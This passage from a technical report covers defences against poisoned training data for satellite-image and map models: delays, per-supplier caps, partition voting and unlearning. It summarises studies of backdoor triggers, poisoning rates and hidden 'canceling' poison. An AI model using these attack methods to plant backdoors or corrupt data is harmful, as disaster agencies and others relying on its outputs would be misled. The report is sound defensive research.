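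The method works because addition follows a known rule. The researchers extend it to models whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, and to some other simple functions, such as shallow decision trees. It might work for a model that estimates crop yield from rainfall and a few other measurements. Nobody appears to have shown that recognising buildings in images has a suitable structure, and there is no obvious way to split a picture of a port into random pictures and combine the answers.

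The user assumes nothing about the suspect model except its average accuracy, but must know something about the correct answers. For a crop model, the user needs enough reliable yield measurements to show that the formula fits, and these are hardest to get where field data are scarce.

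## Limiting the damage of poison that is not found

A builder who can't find the poison can still limit how much of it enters the dataset and how much any one source can change the model. Doing this means treating every source as possibly tainted, which has drawbacks even when every source is clean.

### Waiting before using new edits

One option is to train only on data that other people have had time to correct. A model builder using OpenStreetMap could accept an edit only after it has stood for 30 days, and use the object's previous version until then. Deletions need the same delay, or an attacker could delete a village the day before the builder copies the map. Carlini and colleagues propose a delay for Wikipedia that accepts corrections only from trusted moderators, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to remove genuine entries.

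Publishers can also copy their data at times that are hard to predict. Vandalism on the English Wikipedia lasted 2.5 hours on average. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, a false edit lasting that long would stay out of the copy about 90% of the time. This assumes the attacker doesn't repeat the edit from other accounts.

Delaying the use of new map edits in training does not keep out a false road that no mapper notices. It also makes the training data older, which matters most after a disaster. A 30-day delay would have kept out the new maps of Japan's Noto Peninsula in the first weeks after the 2024 earthquake. An agency could show such edits to rescue teams immediately and still hold them back from training.

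### Capping each source

A builder can also cap the share of the data that comes from any one supplier. Suppose 600 of a province's 1,000 tiles come from one company, and the cap is 30%. The builder can keep all 400 tiles from other suppliers but only 171 of the company's, and must discard the other 429. Alternatively, the builder can keep all 600 and give each about 0.29 times the normal weight in training.

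The cap on each supplier's share of the data has to apply to each district and class, not just to the whole dataset. A supplier limited to 2% of the whole dataset could still provide every tile of one port. A local cap below 50% stops a single supplier from controlling most of the labels in a group, which is what an attacker needs in Gupta and colleagues' simplified model. The cap offers less protection against backdoors, since a few hundred poisoned examples might be enough to plant one, however much clean data the dataset contains.

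A stricter defence is to require independent sources to agree on a label. If a developer accepts a building only when at least two of three independent maps show it, an attacker has to corrupt two maps to add a false building. But the developer also loses every real building that only one map shows, and many of those will be in poorly mapped areas.

### Models that vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a method that can guarantee that a limited amount of poison won't change an answer. The builder divides the training data into separate parts and trains one model on each. A fixed calculation on each example determines which part it joins, so adding poison can't move clean examples from one part to another. Training must also be repeatable, so that the same data always produce the same model. To classify a new image, the builder runs all the models and takes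 the most common answer.

Suppose there are 50 models, and for one tile 32 answer "building", 14 answer "bare ground" and 4 give other answers. An attacker who adds one poisoned example, or removes a clean one, changes one part of the data and therefore at most one model. The worst result is that a model switches from "building" to "bare ground", which narrows the gap of 18 votes by two. After eight changes the vote is 24 to 22. After nine it is 23 to 23, so the answer survives nine changes if ties go to "building" and eight if they go to "bare ground". In general, the number of changes an answer survives is

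r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where n₁ is the number of votes for the winner, n₂ is the number for the runner-up, and t is 1 if the runner-up wins ties and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. If another class could overtake the winner sooner because of the tie rule, the builder uses that class instead.

Altering an existing tile counts as two changes, because the attacker removes the original and adds a new version that may join a different part. Nine changes therefore cover only four altered tiles.

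Levine and Feizi tested this on small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. They also tested a variant for attacks that change only labels. In that variant, all the models share features learned from all the images, without using their labels, and each model is then trained only on the labels in its own part. The table gives accuracy without an attack, followed by the number of changes at which half of the test images still have a guaranteed correct answer.

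| Training data | Parts | Any change: accuracy | Any change: limit | Labels only: accuracy | Labels only: limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 50 | 70.16% | 9 | 90.89% | 25 |
| Small photographs | 250 | 55.65% | 5 | 90.33% | 124 |
| Small photographs | 1,000 | 44.52% | none | 89.02% | 392 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 | 97.09% | 25 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 | 96.76% | 50 |

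With 1,000 parts, the voting models got fewer than half of the photographs right even without poison, so there was no limit to report. Splitting the data into more parts means an attacker has to overturn more votes, but each model learns from fewer examples and makes more mistakes.

The label-only variant looks promising for a builder who takes images from a space agency and labels from volunteers. But it relies on the images being clean, because all the models share the features learned from them. Starting every model from the same downloaded foundation model creates a similar weakness, because a backdoor in that model could affect all 50 votes.

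### Dividing by supplier

The guarantee covers a few changes, but a tainted dataset may contain thousands of poisoned tiles. Suppose one supplier has poisoned 5,000 tiles in a set of 100,000. If the builder divides the tiles at random into 50 parts, each part has about 2,000 tiles, of which about 100 are poisoned. All 50 models may learn the same backdoor and vote for the same wrong answer.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, show how random division fails. They used about 1.28 million everyday photographs, shrunk to 64 pixels wide, and added a black square and a false label to some of them. They counted the attack as successful when a test picture with the square got that label. With 32 poisoned pictures, the attack succeeded 70.27% of the time against a single model and 22.51% against 16 voting models. With 1,281 poisoned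 pictures (0.1% of the data), the rates were 99.49% and 99.00%.

Voting worked much better against a single-pixel trigger, cutting the attack's success rate from 67.36% to 0.35% with the same 1,281 poisoned pictures. This is probably because each model was trained on only about 80 of them, too few to learn such a faint mark. Voting can also help against heavier poisoning of language models. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), an attack that altered 10% of the data recording which answers people prefer succeeded 35.7% of the time against one model and 1.49% of the time against 20 voting models. Neither result is guaranteed, because both attacks made far more changes than the method can provably resist.

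If the builder instead puts all of a supplier's tiles in one part, that supplier gets one vote however many tiles it has poisoned. The calculation is the same as before, but it counts suppliers instead of examples. Suppose ten suppliers' models cast seven votes for "building", two for "bare ground" and one for "water". Two tainted suppliers could narrow the result to five against four, but changing the answer would take three.

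This works only if the builder knows where each tile came from, which is one reason to keep lineage records. Data from suppliers that copied the same map should go in the same part, and so should data from accounts that one person may control, so that one attacker does not get several votes.

A builder can also divide the data by date. Wang and Feizi mention a method that does this to resist attacks that start late or don't last long. It would help against a hijacked account or a ground station that received false signals for a week, but not against a decoy that stays in place for years.

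### The cost in accuracy

In Wang and Feizi's tests, a single model trained on all the photographs was 52.53% accurate. Three models voting together reached 35.92%, and 16 reached 18.29%. The task was difficult, with 1,000 classes, and accuracy should fall less on an easier one. The voting models took less time to train than the single model because they were smaller networks, but 16 of them took roughly six to eight times as long to classify the test photographs.

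Dividing the data by supplier could reduce accuracy more than dividing it at random. A random part of a global dataset has fewer tiles but still includes most regions, whereas a supplier may work in only one country. A model trained on that supplier's tiles may work poorly elsewhere, just as the vandalism detector trained in a Paris suburb failed in rural towns. If only three of ten suppliers have covered a district, poor predictions from the other seven models may outvote theirs. The builder could count only the models trained on tiles of the district, but with three votes, even a unanimous answer is protected against only one tainted supplier. None of these studies divided data by supplier or region, so the size of the extra loss in accuracy is unknown.

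Data whose parts depend on one another are harder to divide. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) examines models that learn from networks of linked items. Dividing the links among more than about 30 parts made the voting models less accurate than a simple model that ignored the links. Dividing a road network might cause the same problem.

The trade-off may be impossible to avoid entirely. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is right, voting comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided each model learns as much as possible from few examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) finds that a few parts can give a stronger guarantee than very many when the models already resist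 false labels well. Using few parts would suit a builder with ten suppliers, though the result applies to very wide networks and only to attacks on labels.

### After a source turns out to be tainted

Suppose the contractor who built the disaster agency's model learns that a supplier of building outlines has been deleting buildings from its data for a year. The contractor first has to find every model trained on those outlines. The search should include models fine-tuned from the affected ones, labels that those models produced, and any test set that used the outlines. Without training manifests, the contractor may have to treat every model from that year as suspect.

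The agency then decides whether to stop using the model. If the supplier worked in only one province and the only concern is missing buildings, the agency could keep using the model elsewhere and have people check its maps of that province. A backdoor is harder to contain, because a trigger learned from tiles in one province might work anywhere. If the agency suspects one, it is safer to go back to a version from before the supplier's first delivery. During an earthquake response, the agency may have no better map, and a suspect map that people check is probably more useful than none.

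Next, the contractor retrains without the supplier's data. If the outlines were used only in fine-tuning, the contractor can start again from the original foundation model. If they were used in pretraining, the whole model needs retraining, which most users can't do themselves. A builder with one model per supplier only has to drop that supplier's model from the vote.

Finally, the contractor tests the old and new models on independent labels, region by region. The tests should include places where only the tainted supplier provided data, because removing that data may have left the new model with no local examples.

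### Why removing only the known poison may fail

The contractor may want to keep most of the supplier's tiles and delete only those it can prove are false. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on CIFAR-10 in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. They added a white mark and a false label to 500 of the 50,000 training pictures, then retrained the model without some of those 500. Retraining did not improve the model's results on marked pictures unless the researchers had found and removed at least 80% of the poisoned ones, because the rest were enough to teach the backdoor again.

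The result was different for wrong labels without a trigger. When the researchers swapped the labels of half the cats and dogs, accuracy on those two classes rose steadily as they removed more of the wrong labels. Partial cleaning should therefore help with deleted buildings but may do nothing about a backdoor.

Removing only some of a supplier's data could make matters worse. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who adds both poisoned examples and examples that cancel their effect. The model behaves normally until someone removes the canceling examples. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) extends the idea to backdoors in which all the labels look correct. Unless the supplier can explain exactly what happened, removing all its data is safer.

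If the contractor knows that an output is wrong but not why, *Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a way to trace the output to the training examples most responsible for it. Those examples may show which supplier they came from.

### Machine unlearning

Retraining a large model is expensive. Machine unlearning is meant to change a model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples, at a fraction of the cost. Researchers developed it mainly to remove personal data when people ask for that.

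Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on models for small photographs and film reviews. They gave each method the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. No method worked against every attack.

The simplest method, further training on the clean data, worked well against an attack that lowered overall accuracy. With 2.5% of the photographs poisoned, it raised accuracy from 69.62% to 86.69%, compared with 89.24% for retraining. But it usually failed against poison aimed at particular photographs, even though overall accuracy looked good.

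Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they tested on simpler models. Poison moves a model's weights further than ordinary examples do, so undoing the change takes more training. Poison also moves the weights in a direction that clean examples barely affect, and backdoors can survive fine-tuning for a similar reason.

A builder rarely has the full list of poisoned examples. One method that Goel and colleagues tested weakens the weights that matter most to the known poison. It removed the backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned pictures were known, but it lowered accuracy on other CIFAR-10 pictures by about 9 points and did not undo the effect of swapped cat and dog labels. Schoepf and Foster (2024) refined the method in *Potion* and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41% in their own tests.

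Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, found that Potion still badly damaged models when the errors were random or swapped labels. REM adds spare neurons to the model, redirects the effect of the poison into them during further training, and then deletes them. They tested it on random wrong labels, swapped classes and a backdoor, with between 10% and 100% of the corrupted examples known. On average, the repaired CIFAR-10 model gave the right label to 81.16% of the corrupted pictures, compared with 53.61% for a model retrained without the known examples and 35.33% for the unrepaired model. Accuracy on clean test pictures stayed around 90% for all three models.

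This doesn't contradict Pawelczyk and colleagues. Retraining works best when the builder can remove all the poison, and REM has the advantage when some remains. The two studies also used different attacks, and REM has not been tested against the subtler ones that the earlier methods failed to counter.

Other recent results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025) found that the success of unlearning varied considerably with the type and amount of poison, even when the builder had identified all of it. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) restored a contaminated model to perfect accuracy, but on an artificial problem with two classes that a straight line could separate. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes existing methods as degrading rapidly when the builder has identified less than 80% of the bad examples.

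A contractor with a few thousand tiles has little reason to risk unlearning, because fine-tuning again takes little compute. Unlearning would be more valuable to the makers of a foundation model, but nobody appears to have used it to remove poison from a model for satellite images. *Source Models Leak What They Shouldn't* (2026) tried unlearning on aerial scenes, including UC Merced, to make a model forget whole classes. *Supervised Contrastive Machine Unlearning of Background Bias in Sonar Image Classification* (2025) used it to make a sonar model rely less on the seafloor behind an object.

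None of the voting studies described here used overhead images, and Carlini and colleagues did not try their delays on map data. None of these works reports a test of source caps for GeoAI either. Researchers could run a fairly simple first experiment by dividing EuroSAT among ten imaginary suppliers, poisoning one supplier's tiles with a known attack, and comparing voting by supplier with voting by random part.
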